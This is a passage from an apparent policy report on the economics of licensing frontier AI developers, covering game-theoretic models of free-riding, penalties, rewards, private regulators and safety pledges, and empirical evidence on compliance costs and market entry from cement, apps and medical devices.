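Buyers in the economic model care about quality because they experience it themselves, but many licence conditions for frontier AI would protect other people. A law firm that uses an AI system to draft contracts gains little from knowing that it refuses to help with biological weapons, so the firm may not pay more for that safeguard.

Safety can be hard to sell even when it protects the buyer. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. But business customers have an indirect reason to care about catastrophic risks, because a government may force a developer to withdraw a model, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Approval would be worth something to them if it made such interruptions less likely.

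Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out sudden disasters. It describes products whose quality becomes clear gradually with use, whereas frontier licensing largely concerns harms that may appear without warning. A few successful tests provide good evidence about whether a product usually works, but very little about the risk of a one-in-a-million failure.

The model requires unbiased test results that nobody can predict, but a developer that knows a test in advance can train its AI to pass. This is less of a problem for AI with a narrow purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A device that reads X-rays has one main task, and a regulator can compare its answers with those of doctors, whereas a general-purpose AI has countless uses and its developer may change it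 after approval.

Finally, approval reassures buyers only if they learn the test results and believe that the regulator is competent and not colluding with the firm. Even without that trust, the approval requirement may keep bad products off the market. The model fits ordinary faults in AI products much better than the catastrophic risks that are the main reason for proposing licences. A developer can reasonably expect approval to win it some cautious business customers, but not enough to pay for all its safety work.

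### Rules for one company or for two

Free-riding can also happen between a developer and the companies that build on its models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) modelled this as a game between two firms. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*).

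One firm, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model. The other, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis. First, a regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split their revenue, the generalist chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist can add more safety. In the simplest version of this game, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount it adds.

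Suppose the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver a final safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeded. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. It still receives half the revenue, 0.245, and has no costs. The specialist has to do all the safety work and keeps only 0.005, barely enough to stay in business. The final level of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

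Safety falls only slightly in this example, but it can drop by almost a quarter when the firms split the revenue equally, because any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 then makes the generalist stop spending. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. Yildirim explains that, in practice, a developer might cut back on outside audits in the hope that the companies using its model will make the final product safe.

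Rules for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5. Safety doubles compared with the unregulated game. Each firm receives 0.5 in revenue, pays 0.25 and keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

The firms could not have achieved this just by promising it to each other. Once the generalist had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, giving it a profit of 0.3125 and the generalist 0.125. The generalist would foresee this and refuse to spend so much. Each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue from it, much as a developer receives only *G*/*N* of the value it creates for its industry.

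Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it lets the firms rely on each other. But their game takes the minimum levels as given, so the results do not show whether a real regulator would choose helpful levels or keep to them once the firms had invested.

How much each firm keeps depends heavily on where the regulator sets the two minimums. If it raised them by half, to 0.75 and 1.5, each firm would be back to keeping 0.1875. If it doubled them, to 1 and 2, neither firm would keep anything, and at any higher level they would abandon the product. The game also assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, which leaves out harm to non-customers, and it has no rival developers. It supports placing duties on developers of general-purpose models, as frontier licensing would, but it does not show that those duties should be as strict as possible.

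### Wanting a regime and joining one

Laufer and colleagues suggest their result may help explain why some companies call for regulation. A developer can sensibly support a rule that costs it money if the rule also binds the companies whose carelessness would hurt it. In the example with five developers, each would vote for a law that made all five comply, because each would gain 3.

The same developer could refuse to join a voluntary regime with identical requirements. Joining would not make the other four comply, so it would give up 2 to gain 1. Even a developer that joins has a reason to do less over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that rivals can undercut a laboratory that spends money on safety, which puts pressure on laboratories to weaken their voluntary commitments.

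Six companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord, which gives signatories few benefits that outsiders don't also get. This is consistent with the condition *G*/*N* + *x* ≥ *c* if the cost of signing is low, which it may well be because each company can choose a lenient auditor. Goodwill from the administration could also have been an excludable benefit.

Market access is a strong reason for a developer to apply for a licence, but not a reason to want a licensing regime, because without one it could sell its models freely. The exception is an established company that hopes the rules will keep competitors out. Insurance or legal protection that did not exist before can be a reason both to want a regime and to join it.

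Developers may support a licensing regime for its public-good benefits, but those benefits will not persuade all of them to join a voluntary one unless the industry is very small or compliance is cheap. To bring in the rest, a government has to make the rules mandatory or offer members something worth at least *c* − *G*/*N*.

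## When will a developer comply, cheat or stay outside?

A developer will comply with a safety regime only if it gains more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them or staying out. Developers may join for the benefits and still cheat, and a penalty large enough to stop them may keep others from joining.

*Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2024) contrasts criminal law, which applies to everyone, with regulation, which constrains only the firms that choose to take part in the regulated activity. A firm can therefore comply, violate the rules or stay out. Regulators also reward firms with good compliance records, in addition to punishing violators. When the standard model of law enforcement includes both the option to stay out and these rewards, the largest possible penalty may no longer be the best one.

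### Why the largest penalty may not be the best

The usual case for large penalties goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender responds to the expected penalty, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine should deter as well as a 50 percent chance of a $10 million one. Inspections are expensive, while a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, so the cheapest policy seems to be inspecting rarely and punishing as heavily as possible.

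This reasoning can fail when inspectors make mistakes and firms can leave. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) gives an example. A regulator inspects every firm but reaches the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. Firms' compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some firms gain 1.5 from taking part in the activity, others gain 0.5, and any firm that stays out gets zero.

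Suppose the penalty is 1. A firm that complies expects to lose 0.25 to mistaken penalties, and a firm that cheats expects to lose 0.75. The high-gain firms make a profit either way, so they choose between complying and cheating, and comply if complying costs them less than 0.5. The low-gain firms would lose money by cheating, so they choose between complying and staying out, and comply only if complying costs them less than 0.25.

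If the regulator now doubles the penalty, all the high-gain firms comply, as Becker would predict. But a low-gain firm that complies now expects to lose 0.5 to mistaken penalties, which equals its entire gain, so all the low-gain firms leave.

The table applies these figures to 100 firms, 20 with high gains and 80 with low gains. The last row replaces the penalty with a reward of 1 for every firm that the inspector believes is complying.

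| Policy | Comply | Cheat | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Penalty of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reward of 1, no penalty | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the penalty reduces the number of complying firms whenever more than two-thirds of all firms have low gains. The compliance rate still rises, from 75 to 100 percent of active firms, so a regulator that judged itself by that rate would count the change as a success. That might be right for frontier AI developers, though probably not for restaurants, because ending ten cases of cheating in frontier AI could matter more than losing ten careful companies.

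The reward brings every firm in, but half of them cheat, hoping the inspector will reward them by mistake. Rewards therefore can't simply replace penalties. One alternative is a contest between models. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that rewarding the most compliant models attracts more participants than a simple pass mark does.

Rewards also affect the choice between inspecting more often and punishing more heavily. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021), a preliminary draft, assumes that a firm earns the reward only if it passes an inspection. In its main example, 50 percent more inspections raise the share of firms that comply from 25 to 75 percent, whereas a 50 percent larger penalty cuts it to about 21 percent. More inspections give a careful firm more chances to earn the reward, while a larger penalty only gives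 it more to lose from a mistake. This result depends on a large reward, which in the example is more than six times the penalty. If the reward is small compared with the penalty, extra inspections can drive careful firms away too.

For an AI developer, the reward for passing might be lighter supervision afterwards, or a result that it can show to cautious customers.

### The range of workable fines

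An amateur's illustration from 2026 uses simple algebra to show how high a fine should be. Membership is worth *V* to a developer, and complying costs *c*. A developer that cheats avoids *c* and gains a further *T*, net of what it spends on hiding the cheating. The fine is *F*, which can also represent the loss of a licence. A cheat is fined with probability *d*, and an honest developer is fined by mistake with probability *m*.

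- Complying yields *V* − *c* − *mF*.
- Cheating yields *V* + *T* − *dF*.
- Staying outside yields 0.

If *d* is greater than *m*, complying beats cheating when

*F* > (*T* + *c*)/(*d* − *m*),

and it beats staying outside when

*F* < (*V* − *c*)/*m*.

The illustration uses *V* = 0.48, *c* = 0.20, *T* = 0.25, *d* = 0.50 and *m* = 0.06. With these values, a developer joins and complies only if the fine is between 1.02 and 4.67. If the fine is smaller, the developer joins and cheats. If it is larger, the developer stays outside, even if it intended to comply. The numbers are invented, so the range is no guide to what a real fine should be.

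Catching more cheats lowers the minimum fine without changing the maximum. If *d* rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the minimum falls to 0.65. More mistakes raise the minimum and lower the maximum. If *m* instead rises from 0.06 to 0.20, the minimum becomes 1.5 and the maximum 1.4, so no fine can both deter cheating and keep honest developers in the regime. Vague rules, such as the EU Code's "state of the art" requirement, make such mistakes more likely.

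### How coverage creates a critical mass

In the same illustration, membership becomes more valuable as the regime covers more of the industry. Its value, *V*, equals 0.80 times the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the regime and open to reliable checks. At 60 percent coverage, *V* is 0.48, the value used above. With a fine of 1.46, which is within the range, a developer gains by joining only if coverage exceeds 36 percent.

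Suppose five developers each have 20 percent of the capacity. A developer that joined alone would lose 0.13. If two joined, each would gain 0.03, and if all five joined, each would gain 0.51. No developer wants to be the only member, but once two have joined, the rest want to follow. The same rules can therefore lead to a regime with no members or with all five. A fine of 4 would raise the required coverage to 55 percent, so members would gain only if there were at least three of them.

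This critical mass comes from assuming that outsiders get nothing. The assumption could hold for a benefit such as a single safety test accepted in several countries, if only members qualified and more countries accepted the test as membership grew. It doesn't hold for a lower risk of catastrophe, because outsiders can benefit from that without joining, however high the coverage.

### Approving some developers by mistake

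Inspectors can also approve a developer that breaks the rules. *Compromising Accuracy to Encourage Regulatory Participation* (Baker and Malani, 2022) argues that an opt-in regime can do better by tolerating some of these errors. A firm that fails the standard has no reason to apply if the test is certain to expose it, but it may apply if it has a chance of being wrongly approved. The regulator then catches some of these firms. Customers know the test is imperfect, so they trust approval less. Baker and Malani find that society can still gain if its welfare depends mainly on identifying firms that fail the standard.

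For example, none of ten careless developers would apply if the test were perfect. If it wrongly passed 30 percent of careless applicants and approval were valuable enough, all ten might apply. The regulator would then catch seven and approve three, on average.

The bargain could be a bad one where a single error is catastrophic. Suppose a careless developer outside the regime has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and approval raises this to 5 percent because hospitals, banks and governments begin to rely on its models. With all ten outside, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.10. With the lenient test, it is 0.15 even if all seven exposed developers shut down, because the three that pass each have a 5 percent chance of causing one. If approval did not lead to more dangerous uses, the figure would fall to 0.03. So a regulator might tolerate errors in a certificate that mainly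 helps it find careless companies, but not in one that leads to riskier uses.

A mandatory licence depends less on this incentive, because a developer can't lawfully sell its model without taking the test. Penn and Patty (2025) study a more general problem in which people who want a favourable classification can comply, cheat or abstain. They find that the most accurate rule does not always favour those with the best signals, because the rule changes how people behave.

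### Safety pledges in models of AI races

Some researchers use evolutionary game theory to study how safety norms might spread. In these models, developers tend to copy others who are doing well, and occasionally try something else at random, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. The results are theoretical and do not rest on data about how AI companies behaved.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) simulates a population of 100 divided into groups of up to 20. Each member can ignore an ethical norm or follow it at some loss to themselves. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have.

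Suppose five laboratories each start with 1 unit. Following the norm uses up 0.1, and each laboratory expects to lose 0.5 unless at least three follow it. If two others follow the norm, a laboratory keeps 0.9 by joining them and expects to keep only 0.5 otherwise. If three others already follow it, the laboratory keeps 0.9 by joining them and 1 by ignoring the norm. If only one other does, joining wastes 0.1. A laboratory therefore gains by following the norm only when its own choice decides whether enough laboratories follow it, which rarely happens in a large group.

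LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and when people think that failure would be likely and harmful. They add that voluntary participation may help cooperation spread, because people inclined to cooperate can choose to work together. They infer this last point from the model's logic and did not simulate it.

The model assumes that everyone who joins complies, and it has no rewards or punishments, so it doesn't cover cheating. It also relies on many small groups that can learn from one another's success. The handful of frontier developers form one small group, which helps, but there are no other groups for them to copy.

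*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties. Two developers race for a large prize. A developer that skips safety measures moves faster, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

Suppose that taking risks makes developers 1.5 times as fast. Two risk-takers then do better than two safe developers if the chance of disaster is below one-third, because the extra speed outweighs the losses. At exactly one-third, the two effects cancel out, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. But each developer also fears losing the race to a faster rival, and in the model this keeps risk-taking dominant until the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent. More generally, if risk-takers are *v* times as fast, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*). When the chance of disaster is between these thresholds,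 both developers would be better off if they both played safe, but neither does.

Punishing all risk-taking can help between the thresholds. Below the lower threshold, it can suppress risk-taking that makes the developers better off, which is all Han and colleagues mean by "over-regulation".

Alternatively, two developers can pledge before the race to play safe. The pledge binds them only if both accept. If one breaks it, the other or an outside institution can slow that developer down. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment, but rivals that would have kept a pledge will then usually take risks too. In the simulations, open risk-taking prevails when the danger is low, pledges prevail when it is moderate, and most developers play safe without a pledge when it is high.

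Punishment has to be effective, or developers will pledge and then cheat. The main analysis covers only two developers. A more serious limit for frontier AI is that it assumes a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If the disaster also did the public harm equal to twice the value of the prize, safety would become the better choice for society once the chance of disaster reached 11 percent, instead of 33 percent. Letting developers refuse the pledge and take risks freely would then be much harder to defend.

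### Private regulators and dynamic licences

Pledges and licences both need someone to detect violations. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that private companies do this work. Governments would require each developer to buy oversight from a private regulator, which could impose requirements and collect fines. These regulators would compete, which should encourage them to find better methods. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that a regulator would have to achieve outcomes set by the government to keep its own licence.

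Whether this works depends on how the government pays the regulators, according to *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023). In the paper's model, a regulator can spend 1 unit on good methods, which catch 60 percent of unsafe developers, or spend nothing and catch none. Developers see the regulator's choice before they decide how safe to be.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch does not work. A regulator with good methods deters developers from behaving unsafely, so it catches no one, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent on those methods. Regulators learn to stop investing in them, and developers go back to behaving unsafely.

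Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant" payments, where the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator whose developers behave safely keeps 0.2 after costs. A poor regulator that doesn't notice its developers cutting corners loses the payment and ends with nothing. If poor methods catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good methods.

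That condition assumes that developers respond to good regulators. If they all cut corners regardless, a good regulator keeps its payment only 36 percent of the time and loses 0.57 on average, so a reckless industry may take a long time to improve. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make good methods worthwhile from the start. But Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead regulators to slow developers down even when risks are low.

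The model also requires a government that can force every developer to use a regulator and can discover what the regulators missed. Because the model matches developers with regulators, it leaves out the danger that developers will look for a lenient regulator, as signatories of the White House Accord can look for a lenient auditor.

*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a 2026 workshop paper, addresses the related danger that market pressure will push private regulators into a race to the bottom. Its dynamic licences tie enforcement to the outcomes people experience from a model. The goal is a *separating equilibrium*, in which compliant and non-compliant models end up in different positions and can therefore be told apart. To reach it, the paper uses "testing by betting", a statistical method that *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also uses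 to design rules for AI.

In a simplified example of the betting, a regulator suspects that a model fails in at least 10 percent of its uses. The developer starts with one token and stakes all it has on each use going well, at odds that would be fair if the model failed exactly 10 percent of the time. Each success multiplies its tokens by 1/0.9, and a single failure leaves it with none. After 29 successes, it has more than 20 tokens. A model that failed as often as the regulator suspected would reach that total less than one time in 20, so the regulator has good grounds to relax the licence.

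This approach suits frequent, visible faults. To rule out a one-in-a-million failure to the same standard, the developer would need about three million successes in a row. A licence that is adjusted in light of experience also can't be adjusted in response to a catastrophe until one has happened.

### Staying outside a mandatory regime

A developer can avoid a mandatory licence by staying below the threshold, moving elsewhere or keeping its model off the market.

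Thresholds matter most to companies close to them. Suppose that a company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, and that the full duties begin above $500 million in revenue and cost $5 million a year. At $500 million, the company makes a profit of $100 million. Above the threshold, it would need $525 million in revenue to make the same profit after paying for compliance. A company that could earn $510 million would therefore make more profit by staying at $500 million. A developer with billions in revenue has no reason to limit its revenue this way.

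Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's computing threshold, which suggests that developers have kept growing. But we can't tell from the number of those models how many developers deliberately stopped just below the threshold.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold compare moving elsewhere with complying or leaving the market in *AI regulation*. Moving is hard for a company with large physical assets in the regulating country, but much easier for one that sells a digital service remotely. Google, for instance, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law. Europeans could use the service, but the scanning was outside the reach of European copyright law. An AI developer could train a model abroad for the same reason, although frontier models need enormous data centres, which are expensive to duplicate.

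Governments can respond to relocation by extending their rules beyond their borders. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Similarly, developers cannot avoid the safety duties in the EU's AI Act by training abroad. Lancieri and colleagues consider relocation relatively rare among regulated companies, partly because companies expect governments to react, but their judgement is not specific to frontier AI developers.

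Withholding a model is the simplest option, and Meta has used it. Its April 2025 licence for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models, barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those versions. The AI Act may not have been the main reason, since its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun and Europe's data protection law already applied. The developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice probably did not plan to leave the European market, since they would then have had little reason to sign.

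## Do stricter rules reduce the number of developers, and who gains?

Stricter rules reduce the number of developers when complying costs more than developers gain from greater public confidence. Studies of cement, apps and medical devices mostly point to fewer entrants, and the cement study found that firms already in the market could profit as a result. For frontier AI, the known costs of tests and paperwork look small next to the cost of training a model, but long delays could be a much larger burden.

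### The entry curve

A small model shows how stringency affects entry. It is an invented illustration, not a published result, and its numbers have no units. Each developer's profit is

10 − *n* − *e*·*s*,

where *n* is the number of developers and *s* is stringency. Each extra developer lowers everyone's profit by 1, because they compete for the same customers. The *net burden*, *e*, is what one more unit of stringency costs a developer in compliance, minus what it returns through public confidence. If a unit costs 3 in tests and staff and brings in 2 from reassured customers, *e* is 1. If it costs only 1 and brings in 2, *e* is −1.

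With free entry, companies keep entering until profit falls to zero, which gives

*n* = 10 − *e*·*s*.

This is the *entry curve*, the number of developers that find it worthwhile to operate at each level of stringency.

| Stringency (*s*) | Developers if *e* = 1 | Developers if *e* = 0 | Developers if *e* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

With *s* = 4 and *e* = 1, six developers break even, since 10 − 6 − 4 = 0. If a seventh entered, they would all lose money. With *e* = −1, fourteen break even under the same rules. Stricter rules attract developers only when the gain in buyers' confidence outweighs the added cost, which could happen if approval reassures enough buyers.

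The model keeps *e* the same at every level of stringency, which is probably too simple. The first outside safety test might reassure many customers, while the tenth might cost as much and reassure hardly anyone. In that case, mild rules would attract developers, but strict ones would drive them away.

The model also treats all developers as identical, so each makes zero profit however strict the rules are. Some developers can gain from stricter rules only if the rules cost them less than they cost others.

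### Why fixed costs weigh more on small developers

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer has to write a safety framework, hire security staff and pay lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on compliance, and a company with $200 million spends 5 percent.

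Waiting for approval is also harder for a newcomer. An established developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a company whose only model is unapproved has to pay for staff and computers without any sales. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) makes this argument about medical devices: delays leave less time to sell a product and force a firm to raise more outside money, which is hardest for small and inexperienced firms.

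Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies, in which the average cost of getting a device through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was $24 million for moderate-risk devices and $75 million for high-risk ones.

### Cement plants after 1990

The US cement industry offers some of the clearest evidence on who gains when entry becomes more expensive. Cement is expensive to transport, so plants compete in regional markets, and the median market has only four firms. Frontier AI also has few developers, so cement is a closer comparison than an industry with thousands of small companies.

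The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing plants to have operating permits. Anyone building a new plant also had to pass a further environmental certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studied the effects using two decades of data. Fifteen plants entered the industry in the years before the change, and four in the years after.

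Ryan inferred the cost of entry from firms' decisions. If firms stay out of a market where they could expect good profits, entering it must be expensive. By this method, the average cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million. The increase is several times the expected price of the certification. The method counts anything that discouraged firms from building after 1990 as a cost of entry, so the new rules may not explain all of the increase.

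Ryan then simulated a typical market under the old and new entry costs. When the market began with two established firms and two possible entrants, the higher entry cost reduced the time that four firms were active by 40 percent. Consumers lost 2.8 percent of their benefit from the market. Producers gained 4.2 percent, and the largest firm's profits rose by 6 percent, or about $33 million. The $33 million estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million.

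In a market that began with no firms, the higher cost reduced producers' profits by about a quarter because every firm had to pay it. The same rule can therefore benefit companies already in the market and hurt those that enter later.

Ryan estimates a nationwide loss to buyers and producers of at least $810 million. This estimate leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so it does not show that the law was a mistake. The study is about costs. Cement is a standardized product, and in Ryan's model a producer's permit does not increase demand for its cement.

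### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent.

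Some of the missing apps would have attracted users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so fell almost as sharply as the total number of new apps. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some successes.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google caused much of the decline. Google was removing outdated and poor-quality apps at the time, the first purge of that size in the store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March, well before the GDPR took effect. The law also applied to apps in Apple's store, which lost only about a tenth of its apps in the period after the law, about the same share as in the period before. Google had also changed how it reviewed and recommended apps, which might explain part of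 the fall in new apps.

This objection makes the headline figure for departures an unreliable measure of the law's effect. Janßen and colleagues have more direct evidence from a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already developed. Since the survey covered only developers still in business, it may understate the losses. Kollnig and Binns themselves accept that the law might have made some apps unviable.

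The GDPR evidence is mainly about cost and lost advertising revenue. The law did not require approval before launch, so this evidence is of little use for estimating how much confidence a licence could create.

### What medical devices show about confidence

Medical devices are a better test, because buyers care whether they work and regulators demand evidence before sale. Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a less strict class, and compared them with similar devices whose rules had not changed at the same time.

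When the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, the number of entrants that had never submitted a device before rose by 600 percent. Moving devices from the middle class to the lightest one raised it by 72 percent. Smaller firms with less experience of regulation had the largest gains in innovation. These results imply that *e* in the entry curve was positive, because lighter rules would have discouraged entry if confidence had outweighed cost.

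Serious incidents did not increase by a statistically significant amount after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. Rogers argues that this was partly because firms in the lightest class could no longer use compliance with FDA rules as a defence in court, so they had more reason to prevent injuries.

However, doctors already knew how these products could fail, so official approval probably added less confidence than it would for a new technology. People are still discovering how frontier AI fails, and Rogers warns that easing the rules for a product at that stage can raise risk.

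*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) found stronger evidence of confidence. It used data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small tubes that keep heart arteries open. Europe required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe. The United States also required them to show that it was effective, which often meant a large clinical trial.

On average, American doctors could choose from 11 stents and European doctors from 39. Most of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, but those stents made up only 23 percent of the ones European doctors used. American doctors therefore lost less choice than the difference between 11 and 39 suggests. These figures also count products rather than firms, and one firm can make several products.

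The extra trials reassured buyers. After a stent went on sale in Europe, its use grew and became steadier if it was also in an American trial. Stents outside those trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town estimate that the European stent market would shrink significantly without any testing.

Testing can therefore increase demand for an industry's products while reducing the number on sale. Society may still be better off with fewer products. In Grennan and Town's model, the American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible ones, and Europe would have gained from requiring longer trials. But their results concern proof of effectiveness, because both regions already required proof of safety. Frontier licences would mostly require proof of safety, often to protect people who are not customers.

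### Who pays for the regulator's education?

European patients also gained from American trials that European rules had not required. Grennan and Town estimate that the benefits of the European market would have been 6.4 percent lower if the United States had tested stents only as much as Europe did. If one country requires thorough tests of AI models, customers elsewhere could likewise learn from the results, while that country's developers pay for the tests.

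Later applicants can benefit in a similar way from the first applicant's efforts. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device with those that followed. Stern used 30 years of data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The first companies spent 34 percent longer in the approval process, an extra 7.2 months. By a rough calculation, this delay added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

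Stern found that approval times fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines, but had little to do with how novel the technology was. Much of the delay for pioneering devices therefore seems to come from the regulator working out what evidence to ask for. Later applicants avoid this wait because the regulator has already worked that out with the pioneer.

Small firms were less often pioneers, which fits the idea that they are least able to wait. In frontier AI, the first applicants would probably be the largest developers, since they already have models to license. They would bear more of the early delay, and smaller rivals could learn from their applications. A regulator could reduce that delay by publishing its test methods before it accepts the first application.

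### Fees, delay and unused licences

A licensing regime can charge developers money, make them wait, or both. Bennett and Estrin (2013), in *Regulatory barriers and entry into a new competitive industry*, model fees and delays in an industry whose profitability is unknown at first. In their model, a licence fee without a delay reduces the number of firms at the start and in the long run. A positive *e* in the entry curve has the same effect.

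Adding a delay can change the result. Some entrepreneurs may buy licences before they know whether they will use them, because a licence lets them enter at once if the industry turns out to be profitable.

Suppose a licence costs 1 and the industry has a one-in-five chance of success. If it succeeds, entering at once is worth 8, while entering after a long wait for a licence is worth 2. A company that buys a licence early expects to gain 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. A company that waits to see whether the industry succeeds buys a licence only if it does, so it expects to gain 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2. Buying early is better, even though the licence goes unused four times out of five.

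A regulator that counted licences would then overstate the number of active developers. This kind of speculation would be easier if a licence covered a company generally rather than a particular training run. For example, the application that *Certified Safe* proposes would be expensive to prepare for a model that a company might never build.

### What does compliance cost a frontier developer?

Good figures on frontier developers' compliance costs are scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the Act would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build a general-purpose model. Its cautious assumptions included San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff working for three months on each model, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first.

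*Certified Safe* says frontier models cost roughly $100 million to train in 2024, so the estimate comes to between $70,000 and $1.34 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that training programmes for the 2026 generation cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For a $300 million programme, the upper estimate of 1.34 percent would be about $4 million.

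The Future Society made its estimate before lawmakers settled the final text of the Act, so the figure could be too low for the rules now in force. The EU's Code of Practice gives no figure. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code says only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The much higher percentages cited in debates about the Act refer to other kinds of AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could be up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. A €400,000 bill would be a serious burden for a company with a €2 million product, but it would be 0.4 percent of the cost of a €100 million frontier model.

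Official estimates can also be too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports three chatbots' estimates of how long first-year compliance with a Californian rule on risk assessments would take. Two estimated between 400 and 580 hours, compared with the official 120. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and the rule is not about frontier models. Even 580 hours is less than four months of one person's work.

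Delay could cost much more than staff time. Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a month more than the model it replaces. A two-month wait for approval would cost its developer $100 million in sales, 25 times the $4 million estimate above. Some of those sales might only be postponed, especially if every rival waited as long. But delay could easily be the largest part of *e* for a strict licence, and estimates based on staff and evaluations leave it out.

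*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. If every developer could use such systems, small companies would benefit most, because fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of their budgets.

Some requirements would stay expensive even as automation reduced other compliance costs. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* gives two examples: human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and a compulsory wait before a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Better AI can speed up a test but cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, so delay would account for more of the net burden as other costs fell.

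### When a safety standard drives out the provider

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how a strict standard could push a developer out of the market. One provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each company over a fee, and the companies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

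Accidents are expensive for the companies that use a model, so the provider can charge more for a safer one, even though it bears none of these costs directly. The provider may still invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because the companies keep part of the benefit.

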